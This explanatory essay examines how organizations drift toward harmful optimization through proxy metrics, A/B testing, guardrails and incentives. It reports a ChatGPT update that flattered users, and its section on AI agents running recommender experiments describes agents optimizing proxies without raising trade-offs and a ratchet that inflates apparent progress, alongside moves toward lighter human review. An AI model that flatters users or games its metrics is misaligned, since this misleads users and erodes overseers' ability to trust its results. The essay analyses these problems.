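# How organizations drift toward harmful optimization without anyone intending it

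## What is organizational drift, and how can it happen without intent?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and feed their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

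Organizational drift is a gradual change in what an organization actually pursues. It results from many local decisions, and nobody decides on the overall change. The stated purpose can stay the same while what the organization builds, rewards and allows changes. Drift can be harmless, but it matters when a company comes to hurt people while its staff believe, mostly with reason, that they are doing ordinary good work.

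Drift differs from accidents, fraud and deliberate policy. In an accident, something malfunctions, as when a faulty update deletes users' photos and engineers restore the backup. In drift, the system works as its builders meant it to. Fraud requires someone who knows the truth and hides it for gain, and a deliberate policy requires someone with authority who sees the outcome, including the harm, and chooses it. Drift can still end in an accident, or become policy without any change in the product. Once executives have read a credible report that a feature hurts people, and have the power to remove it, keeping it is a decision. The claim that nobody intended a harm is therefore about who knew what and when, and it can stop being true as people learn more. Even while it is true, people can be at fault for being careless about a result they never aimed at.

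### What counts as harm

Harm needs a fixed definition, because otherwise critics could call any popular product they dislike harmful. A change is harmful if users themselves, on reflection, judge that it left them worse off, if it injures people who never agreed to use the product, or if it breaks the law.

"On reflection" here means what people say when they know the facts and have had time to think, or what they do when they have an off switch and know about it. Return visits sometimes reveal what users want, but a visit alone shows only that someone chose the app over the alternatives at that moment. A person can open an app forty times a day while wishing they didn't. Heavy use alone is therefore not evidence of harm or benefit. In legal cases, a court's ruling or a company's admission is stronger evidence than an accusation or a settlement in which the company admits nothing.

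### One change, from idea to launch

The leaders of a hypothetical photo-sharing app with fifty million users want it to keep friends in touch. They can't measure that directly, so they track daily active users, the number of people who open the app on a given day. This is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what the company cares about. It is also a top-line metric, one of the few numbers leaders use to judge the whole product. It appears on a dashboard, a page of charts that updates daily and that everyone at the company can open.

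The notifications team has an OKR (objectives and key results), a goal for the quarter with numbers that show whether the team met it. The objective is to help friends stay close, and the key result is 1 percent more daily users by the end of June. In April an engineer suggests an evening message telling users that someone they may know has posted a photo. The message takes a week to build.

The team then runs an A/B test, a randomized experiment. A program randomly assigns 500,000 users to receive the message and another 500,000 to go without, and an analyst compares the groups after two weeks. Since the groups differ only by chance and by the message, a gap too large to be chance can be attributed to the message. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe how the audio-streaming company Spotify uses different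 types of metrics in these tests. A success metric is one the team hopes to improve, and a guardrail metric is one that must not worsen by more than a set margin. In their example, a team tries to increase the minutes of music people play and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case the extra music merely displaces podcasts.

In the photo app, daily users rise by 0.4 percent. The guardrail is the share of users who leave notifications switched on, and the company tolerates a drop of up to 0.5 percent. The measured drop is 0.3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from a drop of 0.7 percent to a gain of 0.1 percent.

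The change fails under Spotify's rule, because the data must rule out a drop larger than the margin and these data leave room for a drop of 0.7. Many companies use a laxer rule. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that most experimentation platforms check only whether the interval contains zero when they judge launches that aren't supposed to move the metrics, such as code migrations. Under that rule, the analyst would report "no significant effect" on the photo app's guardrail.

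The lax rule is perverse, as Alcain and colleagues point out, because a change passes more easily the less the team knows about its effect. Suppose the photo team had tested sixteen times as many users and measured the same drop. The interval would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.4, which excludes zero, so the change would fail, even though the company would now know that the drop was within its own margin. Teams keep using the rule partly because ruling out a small drop takes a very large sample.

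The last step is the launch review, the meeting or procedure that determines whether a tested change goes to everyone. The reviewers see a one-page summary showing that daily users are up, opt-outs show no significant effect, and the cost is low, so they approve the change. Real reviewers consider more than measured effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who described those effects as one of several inputs to a launch decision. Reviewers can use that discretion to loosen a limit as well as tighten it. In the recommender system that *AgentX* (2026) describes, software evaluates the tests and blocks any change that severely worsens a guardrail, but a change that does moderate damage can go to an exception review and still launch if the gain is large enough.

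By July, all fifty million users get the evening message. Some enjoy it. Others pick up the phone at nine, find a photo from someone they barely know, and stay for half an hour they would rather have spent on something else. Nobody at the company has asked them about this. The engineer, the analyst and the reviewers each made a defensible choice. The team now has a new key result to meet.

### Four conditions for drift

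Drift toward harm becomes likely where four conditions meet:

1. A proxy metric stands in for what the organization cares about.
2. A regular step keeps or drops changes according to that metric.
3. The harm is slow, or nobody measures it.
4. Many people share the responsibility, and none of them sees the whole.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* mentions several ordinary reasons why proxies are imperfect, including limited time, limited resources, and information about long-term outcomes that does not exist yet when a decision must be made. For example, journal editors cannot know whether a study will replicate before they accept it. But an imperfect proxy causes drift only if it influences decisions. A company that looks at its daily user count but decides on other grounds will not drift because of that number.

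Organizations drift because of how they choose which changes to keep, and the selection need not be strict. According to Sigerson and colleagues, large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, so even a slight preference for changes that raise the target metric has many chances to shape the product, without anyone intending the result.

The evidence on slow harm is mixed. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, and the workshop's participants agreed that this is too short to observe the outcomes platforms prioritize. In one test, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately made its results worse. Users responded by rephrasing their queries more, so an early count of queries could have looked like success. They lost confidence and came back less often only gradually. But in the participants' experience, long-run effects rarely reverse short-run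 ones, and the exceptions mostly involve changes to content quality, aggressive money-making in games, and pricing.

That counts against the idea that short tests routinely mislead, but only for business outcomes. The long-run measures in these comparisons are mostly things such as activity, retention and revenue, and a product can keep its users for years while many of them wish it were different. A two-week metric can therefore agree with a one-year metric even when both leave out the harm.

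Drift differs from policy because responsibility is divided. If one person saw the whole result and could stop it, that person would either fix it or choose to let it continue. In the photo app, the engineer is responsible for the message, the analyst for the statistics and the reviewers for the launch, but nobody is responsible for the effect on users' evenings.

### Goal displacement, Goodhart and Campbell

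In the 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a process closely related to drift. A bureaucracy trains its officials to follow rules because the rules usually serve its purpose, but the officials come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of the purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The US Labor Department ruled Balchen ineligible for citizenship because Byrd's Antarctic expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. Merton explains why diligent staff defend a target that no longer serves anyone, but he does not explain how an organization keeps changing as it drifts, as a company does when it changes its product every week.

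The best-known law about metrics comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation, and each bank chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once authorities use it for control. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* connects to her study of performance indicators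 in universities.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, arrived at a similar law in the same decade. The more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. A police department under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes can delay recording a complaint until it has solved the case. *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Campbell's idea that participants exploit metrics from Goodhart's idea that a statistical relationship breaks when the rules change.

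Drift can happen without intent largely because metrics can fail even when nobody games them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and only the adversarial one involves gaming. In the causal one, an organization changes a number that is correlated with its goal but doesn't affect it, so the goal gets no closer.

The regressional mechanism requires only an imperfect correlation between measured and true gains. The measured gain is M = G + ξ, where G is the true gain and ξ is the difference between the two. An organization that picks the changes with the highest M is therefore partly selecting for high ξ. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width around zero, a change that measures +1 has an expected true gain of only +0.5, so the organization still gains on average, but less than it thinks. The extremal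 mechanism is worse because hard optimization creates conditions where the old correlation no longer holds, and mild optimization may give no warning. For example, users may be happier with one notification a day, but that doesn't mean they will be happier with twenty.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency whose strength depends on the metric, so failure isn't certain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows formally that how G and ξ depend on each other can matter a great deal, and that whether the effect occurs seems to depend on how the metric behaves at its extremes. Neither Goodhart nor Campbell says much about why an organization keeps trusting a metric that no longer measures what it was meant to. Two people who studied disasters explain this better.

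### Rasmussen's boundary and Vaughan's shuttle

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the firm goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third, the boundary of safe operation, accidents happen. People keep trying small variations in how they work. Managers' efforts to avoid bankruptcy and staff's efforts to avoid overload bias these variations toward the boundary of safe operation. Backup protections can hide this movement, because when a system has several layers of defence, a breach in one has no visible effect and the layers decay unnoticed.

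Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987, killing 193 people. He traces the disaster to decisions in separate departments and firms. A shipyard had added equipment that weighed the ship down. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. Operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently, and pushed to save time. Each group was saving money locally, and none could see how the others' savings had reduced the margin of safety. Rasmussen interprets the Bhopal and Chernobyl accidents the same way.

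Rasmussen gives the clearest account of how sensible local decisions can add up to a disaster. A later computer model, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the behaviour he described, so the mechanism is at least coherent, but finding out whether a given company followed it requires that company's records. The analogy with products is weaker because an app that slowly wears people down may never produce an event like a capsized ferry, which shows everyone where the safety boundary was. Rasmussen also says less about what insiders believe as the safety margin shrinks.

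On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew, because the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the booster joints, had failed. A presidential commission found that NASA managers had gone ahead over the objections of contractor engineers, and it portrayed them as breaking the agency's rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case as an example of organizational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that this hypothesis failed in the thirteenth month, when she checked the most controversial violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed them. For instance, a "waiver" of a launch constraint was a signed document that recorded an extra review. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

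She found a repeating sequence in the records. After a flight, engineers discovered O-ring damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The next flight returned safely, and the judgment became the precedent for accepting further damage, and later more of it. She named this the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers agreed at each step because both had learned to treat compromises between safety, cost and schedule as normal work. Reviews did not break the pattern, because day-long arguments over thick packages of charts at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top, which left out the doubts.

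Vaughan gives the best evidence that people can follow the rules, talk openly and still move step by step toward a catastrophe. But she studied one case, and her reading of it contradicts the official one. Her reading also fits the years before the launch better than the final night, when engineers objected and managers overruled them. NASA's engineers also had physical evidence in the scorched seals, which they could measure after each flight. A company that tests a notification for two weeks may have no such evidence, and its staff can miss the harm without having to explain it away.

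## How can many harmless-looking A/B tests add up to harm?

The photo app's evening message does little damage by itself. But the team tests another change the next week, and so do the other teams. If changes that raise daily use also tend, even weakly, to leave users worse off, the harm to users will gradually add up as the company keeps those changes.

### A model of the drift

Suppose a company runs N tests, each on one change. X is the measured percentage change in the target metric, such as daily users. H is the harm, the percentage by which the change reduces something nobody tracks, such as the share of users who are glad of the time they spent in the app. A negative H is a benefit. Across all the changes engineers propose, X and H follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation r. The company launches every change with a positive X, whatever its H.

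The harm of each change then splits into a part proportional to X and a remainder unrelated to X. Launching on X leaves the remainder averaging zero, so only the proportional part matters. The positive half of a bell curve has a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The mean harm per launched change is therefore 0.8 × r × sd(H), where sd(H) is the standard deviation of harm across proposals. Half the tests end in a launch, so the total is

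total harm ≈ 0.4 × N × r × sd(H).

A company drifts toward harm at the same speed whether it launches changes for tiny measured gains or large ones.

Take a weak correlation of 0.2 and an sd(H) of 0.05 percent:

| Tests run | Expected total harm | Spread due to chance (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.35% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 1.1% |

The average launched change does 0.008 percent harm. Only 56 percent of launched changes harm users, and 44 percent benefit them, so even a reviewer who somehow knew the true effects could look through a dozen launches and find nothing odd. But the drift toward harm grows in proportion to the number of tests, while the random spread in the total grows only with the square root of that number. The drift therefore overtakes the spread after about eighty tests.

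Whether the tests add up to harm depends on the sign of r. If r is zero, the same procedure does no harm on average, and if r is −0.2, the thousand tests leave users 4 percent better off. A team that makes pages load faster may well have a negative r, since users like the change and come back more. *Optimizing for the wrong thing* (2023) argues that algorithms tuned for clicks or immediate revenue end up favouring scams and deceptive ads, in effect that r is positive for those metrics, but it offers no data. The sign has to be measured, and Facebook's feed experiments, discussed later, provide relevant evidence.

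### How far to trust the model

In the model, half of all changes launch, which is too many. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. They also cite an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009, about 10 percent of which led to business changes. If only the top tenth of changes launch, the total harm from 1,000 tests falls from 4 percent to about 1.8 percent. Each launched change then does more than twice as much harm as before, because the company selects more strictly on X.

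A bell curve centred on zero is a reasonable guess for how untracked harms are distributed. Kohavi, in *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, treats effects on sessions per user at Bing as normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 percent, based on thousands of experiments. The worked example assumes harms a fifth of that size. But Bing tracks sessions per user, and untracked harms may be distributed differently. Engineers also mostly try to help users. If their proposals helped users by 0.008 percent on average, that would cancel the drift in the thousand-test example, and nobody could tell this from the tests.

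The formula also gives implausible results when the number of tests is very large. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, which with the same inputs would mean 40 percent harm every year. For most tests, r or sd(H) must be smaller, or the harms must overlap instead of adding up. The model therefore doesn't estimate how much harm any real company does, but it does show that a bias far too small to notice in one launch can add up to harm over many launches.

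More accurate tests make a company drift faster wherever the target metric and the harm are positively correlated, because noise weakens the correlation between the measured effect and the harm. If half the variation in the measured effect is noise, that correlation is only about 0.7 times what it would be with perfect measurement, and the drift slows by the same factor.

### Why individual tests miss the harm

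Suppose the photo app starts measuring H and puts all fifty million users into one test, half in each group. If the measure's standard deviation across users is about equal to its average, as is often true for counts of use, the estimated difference has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.03 percent. The average harm is roughly a quarter of that standard error. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting it would need about 2.5 billion users in each group.

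Running the test for longer may not help either. For several of Bing's key metrics, Kohavi and colleagues found that the confidence interval didn't shrink as the experiment went on. Adding up the results of many tests is also too imprecise to detect the drift. If each of 500 launches has a standard error of 0.2 percent, as in the photo app's notification test, the sum has a standard error of 4.5 percent, which is larger than the drift. A holdout of 500,000 users kept on the old version could easily reveal a 4 percent difference, if someone measured the right outcome.

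Some harm also appears after the test has ended. The advertising company Perion tested display ads on its search homepage with about 197,000 users. After 14 days, revenue per user was 2.2 percent higher in the group with ads, so Perion declared the ads the winner and its developers started work. Analysts kept tracking the same users. By day 90, revenue per user was 2.0 percent lower in the group with ads, because the ads had driven people away.

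Reversals like this seem to be uncommon. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (Schamroth, Gat Kahlon and colleagues, 2019) re-analysed 123 of Perion's experiments. Judged by results at 60 days, the standard two-week test was wrong in 11 of them, and in some of those 11 it had missed a winner. The 60-day results again covered only business measures, such as revenue and searches.

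### Why guardrails let the drift through

A guardrail limits how much each change can lower a metric, but not their combined effect. If the guardrail allows a drop of up to 0.5 percent, a hundred launches that each lower the metric by 0.1 percent will all pass, and together they will lower it by about 10 percent.

Even Spotify's strict non-inferiority rule has this gap. The full version that Schultzberg and colleagues describe tests every guardrail against a margin. It also requires at least one success metric to improve, no metric to get significantly worse, and the experiment to pass its quality checks. With enough users, the rule could block the most harmful of the drift model's thousand changes, which would typically do about 0.16 percent harm. But the average launched change does 0.008 percent harm, far inside a margin of 0.5 percent. Even a test on all fifty million users would rarely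 show a significant decline that small, so the rule would nearly always let the change through. The rule works well for its intended purpose, which is to judge one change at a time.

A strict rule also blocks many harmless changes unless the tests have more users. If a company has ten independent guardrails, and each test has an 80 percent chance of clearing a change that does nothing to its metric, a harmless change has a 0.8 to the tenth power, or less than 11 percent, chance of clearing all ten. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more statistical power. With ten guardrails and one success metric, each test needs a power of about 98 percent, which takes more than twice as many users. A team without enough users can drop some guardrails or use a laxer rule.

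The lax rule described earlier passes any change whose confidence interval contains zero. Alcain and colleagues propose replacing it with an expected loss. They treat the true effect as a bell curve centred on the estimate m, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error s, and calculate

expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The result equals the probability that the change is harmful multiplied by the average damage if it is.

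If a test estimates an effect of −1 percent with a standard error of 1 percent, the interval runs from about −3 to +1 percent, so the lax rule passes the change. But the change has an 84 percent probability of being harmful, and the average damage if it is harmful is 1.29 percent, so the expected loss is about 1.08 percent. Noise raises the expected loss, so it now counts against a change. An estimate of exactly zero with a standard error of 3 percent also passes the lax rule, but its expected loss is 1.2 percent.

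The photo app's notification test had an expected loss of 0.31 percent. With sixteen times as many users, the expected loss would be 0.30 percent, so the larger sample no longer reverses the verdict as it did under the lax rule.

The evidence that expected loss works in practice is thin. Alcain and colleagues applied it to 17 past experiments at Meta, of which an expert committee had launched 14 and blocked 3. A cutoff of 1 percent matched all 17 decisions, but they had chosen the cutoff using those same decisions. When they left out each experiment in turn, the method matched all 14 launches and 2 of the 3 blocks. Three blocks are too few to show how often it would catch a bad change, and a simpler score, the probability of harm alone, did just as well. Nobody knew the real effects of the changes, so the study could only compare the method with the committee's decisions. It shows that the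 method can reproduce reviewers' decisions, which is useful, but not that it prevents harm. The method would also let through a precisely measured harm of 0.008 percent.

### The winner's curse

Companies often use the same experiment to decide whether to launch a change and to estimate how much good it did. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that the estimates for launched changes are then too high on average, because a change is more likely to pass the launch threshold when chance inflates its measured effect. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it also inflates the total when a business unit adds up its wins for the year.

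Guardrails have a version of the same problem, which Alcain and colleagues call the "safe" winner's curse. A team whose change fails a guardrail can adjust it slightly and retest until a variant passes by luck. Suppose every variant truly lowers the guardrail metric by 0.6 percent and each test has a standard error of 0.2 percent. Under the lax rule, each variant has a 15 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five passes is 55 percent. The variants that pass show an average drop of about 0.3 percent, half the true figure, so the launch record understates the damage. This can happen without anyone cheating, because revising and retesting a failed change is ordinary engineering.

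The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward the average of past experiments. It corrects exaggerated wins well. Alcain and colleagues acknowledge that a company that applies shrinkage to guardrails will block fewer harmless changes by mistake, but will need much stronger evidence before it blocks a harmful one.

### The bug that improved Bing's numbers

The drift model assumes that a metric can rise as a product gets worse. Kohavi and colleagues describe a clear example from Bing, where a bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 percent.

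Poor results caused both increases. People searched again, as in Bing's deliberate test, and clicked more ads because the ads looked more useful by comparison. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were to raise its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to do so. Staff could recognize the bug because the results were terrible. A change that made results only slightly worse might have appeared as a small gain on both metrics, and a launch rule based on them would have kept it. So r could be positive, at least for these two metrics and the quality of search results.

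Kohavi and colleagues corrected the metric by breaking it into parts. The number of distinct queries in a month equals the number of users, times sessions per user, times queries per session. An experiment's design sets the number of users. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine helps people find what they need quickly, although a fall can also mean that people gave up. Sessions per user should rise if people are satisfied enough to return. Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments.

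Sessions per user better reflects what users want, but it is hard to improve. According to Kohavi's slides, most experiments at Bing barely move it. Teams looking for a win will therefore be tempted by metrics that are easier to move.

Tracking user metrics can still catch a profitable change that hurts people. In 2013 Bing described a test of extra links inside ads that raised revenue but worsened user metrics, probably because the links took up space. Bing reduced the average number of ads per query to make room, and the revised version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with "neutral user impact". Spotify also stops many changes after testing them, and it regards its reported rollback rate of 42 percent as a sign that its experiments are working. Guardrails like these evidently catch harms that are large enough to measure and that someone chose to track.

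### AI agents that run the experiments

Until recently, the number of engineers limited how many changes a company could test. In 2026, several companies described using AI agents to do much of this work on recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe two agents at YouTube. One proposes changes and scores them on stored data. The other picks the most promising changes, tests them on live users, collects the results and ends the tests that look weak. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the metrics at the end. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for the manual process. At that rate, the drift model's thousand tests would take about ten weeks instead of two to twenty years.

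YouTube's agents can also change the proxy itself by rewriting the reward function, the formula that defines what the ranking model is trained to optimize. In one launch, an agent added a factor for whether a user is actively engaging with content on the site, and a YouTube-wide metric rose by 0.05 percent, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. The stated aim is long-term user satisfaction, and the signals available to the agent include survey responses. But satisfaction is slow and hard to observe, so the agent first scores a new formula on substitutes, such as how well the model's predictions match long watches.

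The guardrails in YouTube's system are lines in the second agent's prompt, such as an instruction to keep a metric from rising by more than 1 percent. They are weaker than checks in ordinary code because a language model can misapply an instruction, although the engineers' final review can catch mistakes. The tests are very precise, with intervals of about 0.03 percent on either side, but that margin is still nearly four times the average harm per launch in the drift model.

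*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports that agents at Meta tried 1,097 changes to the model that suggests searches when a user taps the search bar, and kept 325 based on stored data. In a live test, the combined model raised search volume by 0.23 percent but made the page slower to appear, which worsened a guardrail metric. The agents had optimized only for prediction quality, and Li and colleagues point out that an agent with such a goal won't raise that kind of trade-off by itself. People noticed it because Meta already measured loading time. Search volume is also uncomfortably close to the metric that misled Bing. Other engagement measures moved in a favourable direction, which makes the same mistake less likely, but more searching alone doesn't show that users found what they wanted.

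The short-video company Kuaishou handles guardrails more flexibly. *AgentX* combines several business goals into a single exchange score, so a drop in one guardrail doesn't automatically stop a launch if the overall balance looks good. The system can still react to side effects. In one case, agents boosted videos that people shared, saved or replayed. Watch time rose slightly, but the number of active devices and several measures of variety slipped. After the evaluating agent judged the idea too noisy, the agents added a quality threshold, among other changes. The second version raised watch time by 0.071 percent with stable guardrails. Kuaishou was already tracking all the metrics that revealed these side effects.

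The gaming company NetEase found a problem specific to automated experiments. When a change clears a threshold in a single run on stored data, NetEase's system can keep the change and use the altered model as the baseline for every later trial. A lucky result then becomes part of the baseline, and the log shows steady progress whether or not the model is improving. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) call this the KEEP ratchet in *AutoLR*. They audited 1,586 evaluations, found that the safeguard that adjusts the threshold for noise had been switched off, and couldn't tell how much of the apparent progress was real. The immediate damage is mostly wasted effort, since engineers still choose which changes to test on users and a human review decides what launches. NetEase's protected metrics are also stricter than Kuaishou's exchange score, because a change that breaches the limit on any protected metric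 fails no matter how well it scores elsewhere.

In three weeks, the agents at Kuaishou turned 374 ideas into 100 live tests, which yielded 10 changes good enough to launch. With the same r and sd(H) as before, the drift model gives a total harm of about 0.2 percent for that many tests and launches, roughly the size of the chance spread. But each of the system's three workers produced about 14 times as many launchable changes a week as an engineer working by hand. Harm could add up if companies keep up this pace for years while human review gets lighter.

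Companies differ on how much review to keep. In the system that *AURA* (2026) describes, agents have read-only access to production data, and a named person is responsible for every change that ships. *RecSys Factory* (2026) keeps its quality checks, including code review by engineers, as team conventions instead of enforcing them in software. *CORAL* (2026) lets an agent continuously adjust a live recommender under human supervision, and names stronger automated guardrails as a natural next step to reduce that supervision.

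## What do dashboards and quarterly targets do to the people judged by them?

In the drift model, the changes engineers propose are, on average, neither good nor bad for users, so harm builds up only because of which ones the company launches. But targets also affect what engineers propose. A team that has to raise one number by the end of June will mostly think of ways to raise that number, and some of the easiest ways leave users or colleagues worse off.

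### How two teams can hit their targets and leave users worse off

No single team can deliver a company-wide goal, so leaders divide it up. Suppose the photo app's leaders want 2 percent more daily users this quarter. They ask the notifications and feed teams for 1 percent each. The support team has little influence on daily users, so its key result is to answer 90 percent of requests within a day. The company dashboard shows each team's progress in green, yellow or red.

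In June the notifications team is still short of its target, so it moves the off switch for notifications from the first settings screen to a menu three levels down. Fewer people turn notifications off, more people come back in the evening, and the team reaches its 1 percent target. But 30,000 users a month now ask the support team how to stop the messages. At six minutes per reply, that is 3,000 hours a month, or about 20 full-time jobs. The support team can't hire 20 people, so it sends an automatic link to a help page. If each user then takes ten minutes to find the switch, together they lose 5,000 hours a month.

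| Team | Key result | Dashboard | Cost passed on each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1 percent more daily users | Green | 3,000 hours of support work |
| Support | 90 percent of requests answered within a day | Green | 5,000 hours of users' time |

The guardrail makes matters worse. Hiding the switch raises the share of users who leave notifications on, so the damage looks like an improvement.

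In *My Fitbit Buzzed and I Understood Enshittification*, the programmer Kent Beck guesses at a similar story behind a fitness tracker that buzzes to tell its wearer they are exercising. He imagines that someone built automatic exercise detection and needed a number to prove it worked. An alert would supply one, because every glance at it would count as engagement. Beck has no inside knowledge of Fitbit, so his story isn't evidence of what happened there, but it illustrates why a company might ship an alert that nobody asked for.

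### When a bonus lowers the value of the work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when rewarding a measured task does more harm than good. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of what the tests covered.

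In the model, an employee puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one it can't. The work is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the employer and costs the employee C(t₁, t₂). The employer observes t₁ plus some random noise, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit observed. If the employee puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

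B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. The double subscripts on C are second derivatives, so C₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes as the employee does more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the employer loses for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the net value of more effort on the measured task. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ² is the variance of the noise) or the employee dislikes risk (r), because noise makes the employee's pay uncertain.

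Suppose an extra hour on the measured task is worth $100 to the employer but takes half an hour from the unmeasured one. If an hour of unmeasured work is worth $60, the employer gains $100 and loses $30, so with a perfectly accurate measure the best bonus is $70 an hour. If an hour of unmeasured work is worth $240, the employer gains $100 and loses $120, so any bonus makes things worse. The formula then gives a negative rate, but an employee who can lower their own score without effort would do so, which makes zero the best available bonus however accurately the first task is measured.

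Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an employee who has a single pool of effort and doesn't mind how it is divided. An engineer like this will work 40 hours for a fixed salary and, if asked, split them evenly between features and quality. Even a tiny bonus for features makes the engineer spend every hour on them. If features are worthless without quality, the company then gets nothing of value, even if the bonus gets the engineer to work 50 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which they can't easily write into a contract.

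The argument depends on people doing some unmeasured work without a bonus. If engineers cared only about pay, there would be no voluntary quality work to lose. Most people who build products do seem to do such work, though few would abandon quality entirely for a small bonus. There is some field evidence that effort follows pay. Columbia Business School describes a law firm whose partners concentrated on billable hours and neglected work such as training junior lawyers. When the firm started rewarding that work too, partners did significantly more of it and passed billable hours to colleagues. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* predicts that the problem is more common in jobs that involve non-routine tasks, such as management and software engineering.

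One remedy in the model is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A software company could give one team a growth target and pay another a fixed salary to look after quality. This keeps growth work from using up the time meant for quality, but it doesn't stop the growth team from hiding a switch, because in that case the team is damaging what another team looks after, not neglecting its own work.

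### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The engineer in the multitask model knows that quality matters and neglects it anyway. Managers can also mistake the measure for the goal. If a company tracks a survey score because it wants loyal customers, its managers might come to believe that raising the score is the same as making customers loyal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation. They explain it by attribute substitution, a habit of answering a hard question by answering an easier one. For example, a manager who wants to know whether users are better off may instead check a dashboard to see whether the number of daily users went up.

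Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. As they had predicted, surrogation was more common among managers paid on a single measure of a strategic aim than among those paid on several measures of the same aim. This matters for drift because a manager who has substituted the measure for the aim has no doubts to raise. In the photo app, such a manager would look at the hidden switch, see more daily users, and sincerely conclude that the app was keeping more friends in touch.

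The result also suggests using several measures, which Beck thinks is hopeless. Beck argues that if a company excludes calls that people immediately hang up from "calls initiated", staff who fear for their jobs will find a way around the new number too. Both could be right, because several measures can remind people that each one is incomplete. That helps people who have honestly confused the measure with the goal, but it does less for someone who understands the difference and needs the number to rise. Beck's alternative is a few principles that nobody has to justify with data, such as never interrupting users unless they have asked to be interrupted. A company that adopts one has to accept losing some A/B tests.

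### Do targets make people cheat?

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had 154 students make words from seven letters in each of seven one-minute rounds. They told one group to do its best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, which only the top tenth of students in a pilot study had reached. Students in a third group had the same goal and could keep $2 each time they met it. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine words. They believed nobody could compare their reports with their workbooks, but each student's final round used a unique set of letters, which let the experimenters match the two.

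| Group | Valid words per round | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine when they had eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 5.5 | 10.5% | 15% |
| Goal | 5.8 | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal and $2 | 6.2 | 30.2% | 48% |

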